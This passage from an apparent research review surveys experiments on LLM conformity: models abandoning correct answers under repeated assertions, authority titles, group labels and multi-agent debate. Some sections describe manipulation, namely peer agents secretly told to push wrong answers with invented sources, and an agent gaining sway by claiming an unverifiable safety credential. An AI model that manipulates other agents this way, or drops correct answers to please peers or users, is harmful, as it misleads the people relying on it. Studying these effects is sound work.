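In all these experiments, adding peers exposes the model both to disagreement and to a particular answer, often repeated several times. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the two by removing the peers and keeping the answer.

Hu and Qu used the same questions and four models as Qu and colleagues, and added two smaller Qwen models. After a model's first answer, they inserted six lines that all stated the wrong answer the model had rated most likely. In one version, the lines had no speaker and read only "The answer is", followed by the option's letter. Other versions attributed the lines to numbered people, to named people talking casually or to a panel of expert professors. To see how often models change their answers without these lines, Hu and Qu also asked some to double-check their answers, and gave others six neutral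 reminders, such as to review the question carefully.

| What the model read before answering again | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six lines naming an option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| The wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer six times with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from six named people | 66.8% |
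| The wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |
| The wrong answer in a retrieved reference | 80.4% |

Models gave up 66.5% of their correct answers even with no speaker. The expert panel raised that rate by about 13 percentage points, while numbered people lowered it slightly. The effect appeared in all six models, ranging from 42.0% in Gemma-2-9B to 91.8% in Qwen2.5-7B.

Hu and Qu tested several simpler explanations. Neutral reminders had far less effect, so the extra text alone was not responsible. Models mostly ignored an option that didn't exist, so they were not copying any letter they were shown. Rewording each line left the rate at 65.9%, so the effect didn't depend on exact repetition. Pushing a random wrong option instead of the most plausible one lowered the rate only to 60.7%. Two of the models still lost 75.4% of their right answers when they answered without seeing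 any options.

How the text was introduced did matter. In a smaller test, two models lost at least 85% of their right answers under almost every description of the source, including "a database" and "a person". When the prompt called the same lines an unrelated random string, the loss fell to 52.0%. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat an asserted answer as evidence and that the description changes how much weight they give it. This fits what Deutsch and Gerard called informational influence. The results also mean that models often use text as evidence without being given a reason to.

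Sycophancy may also explain part of the effect. The bare lines reach the model with the request to answer again, so it may take them as a hint from the user. Models still lost 67.7% of their right answers when the lines were presented as a corrupted log, which makes sycophancy less likely to explain the whole effect.

In the smaller test, models lost 91.6% of their right answers after a single unattributed line and 74.7% after six such lines. With named speakers, they lost 51.3% after one speaker, 68.6% after three and 62.7% after six. The models do not seem to have counted votes carefully in either case. A model that treated each line as new evidence should have yielded more to six lines than to one.

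The speaker-free test also gives a more neutral baseline for comparing harm with benefit. When Hu and Qu merely asked models to double-check, the models lost 10.3% of their right answers and corrected 7.6% of their wrong ones. With six named peers, they lost 66.8% and corrected 63.4%. Wrong peers therefore increased losses by 57 percentage points, and right peers increased corrections by 56. Hu and Qu used the same questions and mostly the same models as Qu and colleagues, so much of the gap between harm and benefit in that earlier experiment seems to have come from its split baseline.

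This is a serious objection to the word "conformity". If an agent would have made the same change after reading the answer in a log file, then the other agents explain little, and comparing that agent with a student in Asch's experiment is misleading. Only a few percentage points of a measured 67% conformity rate might depend on anyone having spoken. Hu and Qu recommend that researchers report the speaker-free rate first and count only the rest as social influence.

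Agents that check one another have to read one another's answers, and those answers alone are enough to change their own. Hiding the names of the agents that gave each answer would probably not help much. The problem arguably extends beyond groups of agents, because a wrong answer can do the same damage when it reaches an agent through a shared document or a search result.

### Small models, fixed options and no tools

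The headline rates come from models that were small and old by late 2026. Neither Qu and colleagues nor Hu and Qu tested a model with more than 9 billion parameters. Some newer open models tested by Hussain and Nielbo switched to the majority's wrong answer much less often on exam questions. On those questions, Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, adopted a unanimous wrong answer in only 3.4% of the cases where it had been right, but the figure rose to 23.9% on hard science questions and 43.8% on short factual questions.

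Conformity rates also vary between experiments by more than the differences between models seem to explain, so a single figure for how often language models conform would not mean much. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open models against seven peers that all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time, well below the 32% the paper cites for people. This rate is a share of all trials, including those where the model was wrong at first, and the tasks included a text version of Asch's line-judging test.

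Most of these tests use multiple-choice questions because they are easy to score, though real work rarely comes with a list of options. The format doesn't seem to cause the conformity, since models yielded more on the short factual questions, which had no options, than on either multiple-choice set.

The limits on thinking may matter more, since many of these tests require an immediate answer. When Soffer and colleagues told models to reason step by step first, the rate of yielding fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning lowered harmful revision under six wrong peers from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also lowered beneficial revision under six right peers from 52.7% to 32.5%. None of these experiments let a model run code or look something up. Agents in working systems often can, so they have another way to settle a disagreement besides weighing their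 own answer against their peers'.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. All six moved towards the group when choosing a word to complete a sentence. When the peers all picked a word that the model sometimes wrote on its own, that word's share of the answers rose by 22 percentage points with one peer and by 49 with ten. Most of the increase came with the first five peers. With ten peers, the rise ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

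The models also moved towards words they had never written, by 30 points if the word was close in meaning to their favourite and by 24 if it was somewhat close. If the word changed the meaning of the sentence, the average shift was zero, and no model moved by more than two points. At least on this task, current models don't follow a group to an answer they find implausible.

The experiment used only ten sentences, and none had a single right answer. Switching from one suitable word to another does no harm, so the experiment can't show how often these models would give up a correct answer. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on questions that do have right answers, and it accepted a user's wrong suggestion in between 7.1% and 20.4% of cases, depending on the subject.

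The limit of conformity to plausible answers is only partly reassuring for agents that check one another, because absurd errors are easy to catch and the mistakes that get through usually look reasonable. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also suggest that someone could lead a model far from its own view through a series of small, plausible steps, each backed by a few agents, but they did not test this.

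## Experiments that vary who is speaking: rank, expertise, confidence and group

In most conformity experiments, the scripted peers are identified only by a number or a first name. Agents in working systems often differ in other ways, such as having the title of supervisor, specializing in security or running on a stronger model. Other agents should give weight to these differences if they indicate who is more likely to be right. Qu and colleagues found only a modest effect when they gave one of six peers a senior title, but researchers who designed experiments around the speaker's identity have found larger effects.

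### Formal rank, respect and expertise

In 1959 the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven listed five kinds of power that one person can have over another. A role name alone can give someone three of them. People have legitimate power if others accept that they have a right to give directions, as a judge or a foreman does. Referent power comes from respect and the wish to be like someone, and expert power comes from the belief that someone knows more. The other two, the power to reward and the power to punish, depend on what a person can actually do.

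*Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested three role names for each of three kinds of power: legitimate (judge, foreman, management), referent (supervisor, leader, mentor) and expert (specialist, expert, attorney). An agent called "General Public" and a partner with one of these names discussed which of two texts was better. Their instructions were otherwise identical. The agents alternated for 12 turns, with General Public going first. The researchers asked the partner which text it preferred after its first turn, and asked General Public at turns 1, 4, 8 and 12. If the two agreed more often at turn 4 than at turn 1, General Public had moved towards its partner.

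The experiments used two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and 140 pairs of texts from two collections. DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows how many percentage points agreement rose between turns 1 and 4, averaged over the three names of each kind.

| Partner's role | GPT-4o, first collection | GPT-4o, second collection | DeepSeek R1, first collection | DeepSeek R1, second collection |
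|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 1.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Referent | 8.4 | 18.3 | 11.7 | 9.4 |
| Expert | 7.9 | 14.4 | 10.4 | 8.3 |

With GPT-4o, respected and expert partners swayed the General Public agent more than partners with a formal post did. Choi, Kwon and colleagues report the same pattern for DeepSeek R1, but their figures show hardly any difference between the kinds of role. DeepSeek's agents already agreed on 78% to 93% of pairs at turn 1, which left little room for any role to have an effect. The classification of roles is also debatable, since a supervisor holds a formal post as much as a foreman does. In both models, most of the change had happened by turn 4, and eight more turns added little.

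To separate the effect of the name from that of the arguments, the researchers took conversations between two General Public agents and changed only the second agent's name. GPT-4o's two agents originally agreed on 91.3% of the first collection at the start, but only 54% to 74% when the second agent had an authority label. DeepSeek's agreement fell from 93.8% to between 80% and 88%. The labelled agent had read the same words but was less likely to share its partner's opening opinion. The label therefore worked largely by making its holder keep to its own opinion, while the partner gave way as it tended to do anyway. Two General Public agents also moved closer together without an authority label, from 91.3% agreement to 98.8% by turn 4.

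GPT-4o's labelled agents gave the two texts equal scores in 12% to 45% of cases. These neutral verdicts had no influence on General Public, which by turn 4 almost never agreed that the texts were equal. When the labelled agent preferred one text, agreement rose by an average of 28.7 points for legitimate roles, 32.3 for referent roles and 35.9 for expert roles.

The researchers deliberately chose a task with no right answer, so that agents wouldn't converge simply because one of them was correct. The results therefore can't show whether the partner was wrong to give way, but they do suggest that giving a reviewer an important title may make that reviewer harder to correct.

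### Students, physicians and professors

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested whether people with more expertise influence models more. They gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. After each question, one line stated which option a person thought was right, without giving a reason. On the medical questions, that person was a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on one set of medical exam questions.

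| Person who gave an answer | Accuracy when the person was right | Accuracy when the person was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

The physician's answer had a large effect whether right or wrong, and wrong answers also made the model more confident in the option it chose. The students' correct answers made the model less accurate, as if a novice's support counted against an option. Llama-3.1-8B also lost accuracy on three of the four question sets when the least qualified person gave the right answer.

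Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as other models. But they took each answer directly from the probabilities the model gave to the options, without letting it write anything first, so they left out the step that makes a reasoning model different. This may also be why the models got only 18% to 36% of the mathematics questions right without any endorsement. Guessing among five options would give 20%, and a model that is close to guessing has little reason not to follow a professor.

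### Human experts, friends and other models

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* compares how four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, respond to answers to yes-or-no questions attributed to friends, experts or other language models. The models read that one, three, five or nine members of one of these groups had given the same answer. The experimenters made that answer right half the time for each group.

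The models gave the wrong answer on 36.5% of reading-comprehension questions when nine experts had given it, and on 16.0% when nine other language models had. The figures were 39.0% and 15.5% on questions that need several steps of reasoning, and 63.9% and 38.7% on moral judgments. Friends had about the same influence as other language models. The percentages include questions the models would have got wrong anyway, which made up 4% to 12% of the first two sets.

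In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. The models being tested changed their original answer in only 4% to 13% of cases. When they did, they moved towards a human expert 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the questions, but towards a human friend only 28% to 40% of the time, so they sided with the other model more often than with a friend. The source's expertise seems to matter more than whether it is human. The experiments did not include a language model labelled as an expert, so they can't show whether a specialist agent would have as much influence as a human expert.

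### Majorities from the same group and from another

Group membership can affect conformity even when it has nothing to do with expertise. Soffer and colleagues also varied whether the seven peers who gave wrong answers belonged to the model's own group (the in-group) or another (the out-group). They divided participants in three ways: AI against human, the model's own family against GPT models, and an arbitrary Blue group against a Green one. They scored only questions that the model had answered correctly alone, so their conformity rate measures how often the model gave up a correct answer for the majority's wrong one.

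The conformity rate was 13.3% with no group labels. On average, it rose to 16.7% when the majority came from the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when it came from another. Soffer and colleagues compare this with a 1990 experiment in which people conformed 58% of the time with an in-group majority and 8% with an out-group one. The in-group effect is much smaller in models, and it was not statistically significant when the groups were model families.

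The meaningless colour labels produced the largest out-group effect. A Green majority persuaded a Blue model in only 4.2% of cases, against 6.9% for a majority of GPT models and 11.8% for a majority of humans. The human rate did not differ reliably from the 13.3% for unlabelled peers. Training that rewards taking people seriously might explain this, but the models may also have assumed that unlabelled participants in a study were human.

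The rate was lower with an out-group majority because the model gave the Green peers' answer less weight, not because it checked the question more closely, since it had to reply with only a letter. It would presumably have given their answer less weight even if they had been right, but the experiment had no correct majorities to test this.

The experimenters also gave peers a safety credential, describing them as "safety-aligned" or as having passed a safety audit. When the prompt gave the model no standing of its own, a wrong majority with the credential raised conformity to 19.6%, and a wrong majority without it lowered conformity to 6.2%. The credential was a single sentence that the model could not verify, so an agent could gain influence by claiming to have one.

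### Why one ally did not help

A single ally, meaning a peer who gives the right answer, did not protect models as it had protected Asch's subjects. When Soffer and colleagues had one of the seven unlabelled peers give the right answer, average conformity barely changed, from 13.3% to 14.1%. It rose in five of the 12 models, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and fell by 0.6 to 3.5 points in the four models with at least 27 billion. The smaller models' conformity stayed high with one or two allies, then fell steeply, to about 3% when four of the seven peers, a majority, were right.

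The smaller models seem to have followed whichever answer had more support. If so, one ally changes the vote from 7–0 to 6–1, and the same answer still wins. Asch's subjects could see the lines for themselves, and part of their difficulty was being the only person to disagree. An ally removes that difficulty. Language models may feel no such pressure, in which case an ally can help only by adding evidence, and one vote adds little. This also fits Hussain and Nielbo's finding that a dissenter did reduce conformity in a group of four peers, where one vote is a larger share of the total.

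With group labels, a correct ally could increase conformity to the wrong answer. The table shows this conformity averaged over the three ways of dividing participants.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Correct ally from the model's group | Correct ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

Conformity was highest when the majority belonged to the model's group and the only correct peer was an outsider. A simple explanation is that the model discounted the correct answer because it came from an outsider. Safety credentials made the effect larger. When the model itself had a credential, a majority that shared it produced 23.5% conformity, and adding a correct peer without the credential raised this to 35.8%.

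This matters for systems that combine agents from several companies, where the agent most likely to notice a shared mistake is often from a different family. It also matters for human reviewers. When a single human gave the right answer against a majority of AI systems, models followed the AI majority 20.0% of the time, compared with 17.4% when no human objected. This is consistent with the strong influence of human experts in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, because the humans here had no expert label and the prompt told the model that it was an AI system.

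Step-by-step reasoning, which halved conformity to an unlabelled majority, also removed most of these group effects. Conformity was 8.1% with in-group majorities and 5.6% with out-group majorities, neither reliably different from the 6.7% for unlabelled peers. An out-group ally no longer increased conformity to an in-group majority. The one clear effect left was that an ally from the model's own group cut conformity to an out-group majority to 3.9%. With reasoning, adding one unlabelled ally raised no model's conformity by more than 1.2 points. Developers who limit reasoning to save money may therefore bring the group effects back.

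### Confidence and track records

Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, tested how an agent's confidence in its own answer and in a peer's affects whether it changes its answer. They recorded the probability that GPT-4o mini gave to each option, then had one peer give the model's first choice, its second choice, a random option or its least likely option. The model changed its answer in 48% of cases when the peer gave the model's second choice and in 29% when the peer gave the option the model considered least likely. It changed most often when its confidence was low in its own answer and high in the peer's. On factual questions, seeing a peer give the model's second choice also made the model less accurate.

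Cho and colleagues call the second quantity the peer's "perceived confidence", but the peer expressed no confidence, and the quantity measures how plausible the model already found the peer's answer. The result therefore resembles Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's, in which models followed a group only when its answer was a plausible word. Changing how the peer was described had a smaller effect. The model changed its answer in 51% of cases when the peer had a graduate degree and 46% when the peer had only finished high school, and in 55% of cases when the peer was an expert in the question's subject and 48% when the peer was an expert in another.

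Cho and colleagues also tried to make five agents as receptive to one another as possible. Each agent read that its peers had graduate degrees, saw the peers' reasons and saw disagreeing answers first. On difficult exam questions, all five agents ended up agreeing on the right answer 29% of the time, compared with 18% when the format was random. The researchers take this as evidence that herding can help a group. But the receptive agents always saw their peers' reasons, and step-by-step reasoning raised the same measure from 4% to 23% even when the agents answered separately. The gain may therefore have come from better arguments rather than a greater willingness to follow.

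A peer's past performance is a better guide than a degree, provided that the record measures accuracy. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduces KAIROS, a test that resembles a quiz contest. The model sees earlier questions with its own answers and its peers' answers, then a new question with the peers' answers to it. Each peer has a trust level between 0% and 100%, which is the share of earlier rounds in which the peer agreed with the model, not the share in which it was right. A peer that always agreed with the model was therefore exactly as accurate as the model in those rounds, whether the model was right 90% of the time or 40%. An agent that gives weight to such a peer may only be trusting its own opinions.

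Song and colleagues measure both directions of change. Their "utility" is the beneficial revision rate, and their "resistance" is the share of right answers that survive, or one minus the harmful revision rate. They report that models typically lost more right answers than they gained through peers' corrections, but this compares counts, not rates.

### Stronger models and longer arguments

An agent can also gain influence without any label, by writing more persuasively. *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) staged debates on five contested questions, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. After each of three rounds, a GPT-4o agent told to stay neutral chose the more persuasive side. The debaters were pairs of larger and smaller models from the same company, such as GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5. The table shows how often the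 neutral agent chose the side with the advantage, averaged over debates where that side argued for the proposal and debates where it argued against.

| Debaters | Chosen side | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two larger models against one larger model | The two | 62% |
| Two smaller models against one smaller model | The two | 65% |
| One larger model against one smaller model | The larger | 67% |
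| Two larger models against one smaller model | The two larger | 79% |
| One larger model against two smaller models | The larger | 62% |

One stronger model outweighed two weaker ones, and in the statistical analysis a model's strength explained more of the result than the number of debaters did. The neutral agent didn't know which model had written which argument, so it may have chosen the better arguments, as a judge should. Because the questions have no agreed answer, nobody can tell whether the stronger model was more often right or only more eloquent.

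Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, used questions with right answers. A representative agent read the answers and reasons of five peers and then gave the group's final answer. Zero to five of the peers had secret instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer, inventing sources if necessary. Most models stayed fairly accurate with one or two of these adversaries, but their accuracy collapsed once there were three, a majority. Gemma3 12B's accuracy fell below 10% with five. The accuracy of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, also dropped sharply at three when it acted as the representative.

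The prompt made yielding more likely. It instructed the representative to choose an answer based on the other agents' responses and, in the main experiments, not to explain its reasoning. An agent that followed the majority was therefore partly doing as instructed. But developers do write prompts like this for agents that summarise a group's work, and the result shows how little protection such an agent offers when most of its sources are wrong.

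More capable adversaries usually did more damage. For example, a Qwen2.5 7B representative became less accurate when its adversary was switched from Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 14B. But on several tasks, Qwen2.5 14B adversaries misled Qwen representatives more than GPT-4o adversaries did, although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model. A Qwen2.5 14B representative tended to do better when its adversaries ran on almost any model other than its own. Ko and colleagues suggest that an agent finds an argument more persuasive when it resembles what the agent itself would write. The peers weren't labeled by model family, so this effect is separate from that of the in-group labels Soffer and colleagues tested. It is another reason to choose reviewers from different model families.

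A lone adversary also did better with a longer argument. When Ko and colleagues extended its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B on questions about social stereotypes fell by 3 to 4 points. Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 points on questions where the text clearly gave the answer, but hardly any where the right answer was that the text didn't give one. They also asked three adversaries to stress their credentials, use formal logic or appeal to emotion. This had no further effect on the 7B model, but the 14B model, which was more accurate overall, lost up to 7 points on some questions.

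### When deference is justified

Measuring deference requires an estimate of how much weight a speaker's answer deserves. For a yes-or-no question this is easy to calculate. If a source is right with probability *r*, and its errors are independent of the agent's, its answer should change the agent's odds as follows:

odds of the source's answer afterwards = odds beforehand × *r* / (1 − *r*)

Suppose an agent is 80% sure that a contract allows cancellation, and a specialist says that it doesn't. The agent's odds for the specialist's answer start at 1 to 4. If the specialist is right 90% of the time, these odds rise to 9 to 4, or 69%, and the agent should switch. If the specialist is right 70% of the time, they rise only to 7 to 12, or 37%, and the agent should keep its answer. If the "specialist" is another copy of the same model with a different title, its errors are not independent of the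 agent's, and its answer deserves less weight in both cases.

Applying the formula to published results makes some apparent bias look reasonable. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* measured how far nine wrong sources changed the odds that Llama 3.3 70B gave to their answer. The log-odds rose by 7.97 when the sources were labeled as experts, 3.70 when they were labeled as other models and 2.31 when they were labeled as friends. If the sources were independent, a rational agent would make these shifts if it believed that each expert was right 71% of the time, each model 60% and each friend 56%. None of these guesses is absurd. The sources were right only half the time and so deserved no weight, but the model could not tell this from the prompt. The experiment shows that labels have a large effect, but not whether the effect is too large.

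In *Who Endorsed It?*, whether DeepSeek R1's deference to the physician is a fault also depends on how often the physician is right, which the experiment doesn't establish. Given the model's scores with and without the physician, following the physician would raise its accuracy overall if the physician were right more than about 48% of the time, assuming that the physician and the model don't find the same questions difficult. The first-year student is a clearer case, because the model did worse with the student's answer than without it, whether the student was right or wrong.

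An experiment could separate justified from unjustified weight given to peers by assigning each peer a label and a record of accuracy, and varying them independently. A peer called "specialist" might have been right on 5 of 10 earlier questions, and one called "trainee" on 9 of 10. An agent that weighs evidence should follow the trainee, and any remaining influence of the specialist's title would be deference. The record has to show which answers were correct, which the record in KAIROS does not. The peers should also use the same words under both labels, as in the second experiment by Choi, Kwon and colleagues, since otherwise the effect of a better argument could be mistaken for the effect of a title. The experimenter could then compare the change in the agent's odds with the change that the record supports.

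Formal rank can make a decision binding even if it is wrong. An agent may be right to carry out a judge's ruling, for example, but the ruling doesn't change facts such as the number of days in March. In most of these experiments the agent gives only one answer, which could mean that it accepts the decision as binding or that it believes the decision is correct. Asking for the agent's own view separately from its action would distinguish the two, and would let an agent comply with a senior colleague while recording its objection.

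## Live debates over several rounds

Experiments with scripted peers can show how one agent responds to others, but not whether a group benefits from discussion. In a live debate, every agent can change its answer, so right answers can spread as well as wrong ones, and any errors are the agents' own rather than scripted. Experimenters lose control over what each agent reads, but they can compare the group's final answer with the answers the same agents give without debating.

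### The 2023 protocol

Two papers from 2023 made debate popular. Yilun Du and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 exchange answers and, according to *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), reported gains in arithmetic, reasoning and writing biographies. Tian Liang and colleagues added a judge to pick the most convincing argument, and tested their method on tasks including machine translation. They hoped agents would notice flaws in one another's reasoning that they missed in their own. Within two years, other researchers often found that copies of one model did no better by debating than by voting on the same computing budget.

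Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, reuse Du and colleagues' protocol. Each agent first answers alone and briefly summarizes its reasoning. In the next round, it reads the others' responses alongside its own and is prompted to treat their reasoning "as additional advice", examine all the solutions and give an updated answer. After a second such round, the majority answer becomes the group's answer.

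The prompt includes no warning that the advice may be wrong. A group can also score higher than a single agent after this procedure even if the exchange didn't help, because the group has had several attempts and a vote, and each agent has reconsidered the question. To show that the exchange caused the gain, an experimenter has to compare the debate with a vote on the first answers and with agents that reconsider alone.

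### Reconsidering with and without peers

Hao and colleagues made both comparisons. Their five copies of GPT-4o disagreed on some exam questions, and 1,040 of these went on to a second round. Each agent then answered each question again under three separate conditions, always starting from the same first answer. In one condition it saw nothing from its peers, in another it saw only their answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning. The table shows the results and the number of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) used.

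| What the agents saw | Agents that changed their answer | Agents that were right, disputed questions | Group votes that were right, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, before any exchange | – | 36.88% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Nothing from peers | 36.98% | 42.17% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Peers' answers | 46.85% | 44.48% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 50.56% | 45.87% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

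More than a third of the agents changed their answer when they reconsidered it alone. Without this control, a researcher would probably have attributed most of the changes that agents made after seeing their peers' answers to conformity. Of those 2,436 changes, 55% came from agents that also changed their answer when alone, though not always to the same one. Another 39% (960 changes) came from agents that kept their answer when alone but adopted a peer's answer after seeing it.

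On the disputed questions, reading peers' reasoning made individual agents 3.7 percentage points more accurate than reconsidering alone. It didn't improve the group's vote. Compared with reconsidering alone, full debate turned the group's answer from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on another 107, and it used 57% more tokens. One reason may be that many corrections came in groups whose majority was already right, so they didn't change the vote.

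Reading their peers' reasoning also moved agents both toward and away from right answers. In 487 cases, an agent kept its answer both when working alone and after seeing its peers' answers, but changed it after reading their reasoning. Of these changes, 146 were from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong and 175 from one wrong answer to another.

The 37% figure is specific to one model and one prompt. On 198 hard science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. On the exam questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its disputed answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it could see its peers' answers, which may have made it more likely to keep its own.

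### When corrections outweigh harm

Hao and colleagues found that peers corrected agents more readily than they misled them, while Qu and colleagues found the opposite with scripted majorities. Much of the difference comes from how many peers share an agent's view. In a live debate, agents that start right tend to have peers who agree with them. Of the 1,466 that started right and held firm alone, 768 had three of their four peers agreeing with them, compared with 270 of the 920 that started wrong with a right peer available. Agents with less support are more likely to change their answers, whether or not they are right.

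Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents that had equal support. The table covers agents that saw only their peers' answers.

| Peers who shared the agent's first answer | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 60.1% |
| One | 41.6% | 47.9% |
| Two | 22.4% | 34.0% |
| Three | 6.3% | 18.9% |

With the mix of support held equal, agents lost 24.4% of their right answers and corrected 33.1% of their wrong ones. The gap of about 9 points is half what it was before this adjustment.

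The top row is the closest to a scripted majority, and harm was the more common outcome there. When agents also saw their peers' reasoning, those with no support lost 95.9% of their right answers and corrected 75.8% of their wrong ones. The comparison is slightly biased towards harm, because a right agent can go wrong by copying any mistaken peer, while a wrong agent has to copy one that is right. But only 98 of the 1,466 agents that started right were isolated in this way, whereas scripted majorities isolate every agent.

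The baselines also differ. Hao and colleagues compared their agents with agents that reconsidered alone, while Qu and colleagues used a split group as a baseline, which made corrections look weaker.

Agents may still be poor at spotting a right answer. In a further test, Hao and colleagues took 250 agents that had started with a wrong answer and kept it, and scripted the answers of their four peers. When three peers agreed on a wrong answer and the fourth gave a different wrong one, 5.6% of the agents ended with the right answer. This rose only to 14.0% when the fourth peer gave the right answer, but reached 61.2% with two right peers and 89.2% with three.

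The main GPT-4o experiment is also the only one in which corrections clearly outnumbered harmful changes. On the same exam questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 40 corrections and 39 harmful changes, and Qwen3-Plus made 39 and 37. These experiments had only one round of exchange, so they don't show what happens when agents keep reading one another.

### Majorities in logic puzzles

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) followed debates step by step on puzzles with known solutions. Each character is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The agents have to work out everyone's role from what the characters say. In most experiments, three agents each proposed a full solution separately, then discussed one character at a time, taking turns to argue and then revising their views. A majority vote settled each character's role.

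Agents that began a discussion in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. When they began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended right in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one team, in 3.6%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to majority pressure, but a weak model may also stay wrong because it can't solve that part of the puzzle. Of the kinds of change they tracked, overturning a wrong majority had the strongest association with final accuracy, and the association was stronger in puzzles with more characters.

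Strong members didn't always improve their teammates' answers. Wu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the soundness of each argument. On puzzles with eight characters, agents that received highly rated arguments from GPT-5 mini ended with the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 93% when such arguments came from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. Wu and colleagues suggest that weaker models can't tell how good a strong model's arguments are.

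The two speakers had different listeners, though. In the teams compared, GPT-5 mini argued with Qwen Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while GPT-4.1 mini argued with Qwen Flash and the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how capable the listeners were. Isolating the speaker's effect would require pairing the same listeners with each speaker on the same puzzles.

### Ten copies of one model

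In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested larger groups over more rounds. Ten copies of one small open model answered a question, then revised their answers twice. In the debate condition, each agent read the answers, confidence ratings and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In one control, the agents revised without seeing the others' responses. In another, they read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone would change their answers. The questions were arithmetic word problems with unusually large numbers and exam questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The table shows how often the group's vote was right after the third round, and how often one agent was right on a single attempt.

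| Test and model | One attempt | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Arithmetic, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Exams, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Exams, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |
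| Exams, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

Debate never beat reconsidering alone, although the differences for Llama were small enough to be chance. It also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Debate more than doubled Qwen's arithmetic score compared with a single attempt, but most of that gain came from the chance to revise. The first prompt limited agents to four lines and the revision prompt didn't, so some of the gain may have come from having more room to work.

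Ministral lost 70% of its right answers between rounds on arithmetic, but this is weak evidence of peer influence because the token limit may have cut off some of its answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna capped each answer at 350 tokens, and peers' reasoning made Ministral write longer answers. On the exam questions, the same cap cut off so many answers that 82% were unreadable, so they raised it there but kept it for arithmetic.

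In arithmetic debates among Qwen agents, the beneficial revision rate was 18.8% and the harmful rate 6.9%, yet the group did slightly worse than agents that never read one another's output. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to the vote, which can settle on a wrong answer even when individual revisions are mostly good. But agents that reconsider alone also correct themselves, so a beneficial rate above the harmful one doesn't show that peers helped.

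The experiment used non-reasoning models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which limits what it can show about stronger agents. In a preliminary run, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the most common answer even more.

### Groups of unequal ability

Debate can lower accuracy even when a group mixes different models, which seems an obvious way to avoid the blind spots that copies of one model tend to share. Wynn and colleagues formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the much weaker Mistral-7B, and compared each group's vote after two rounds of debate with a vote on its first answers. Debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on common-sense questions, in seven on exam questions and in four on school mathematics.

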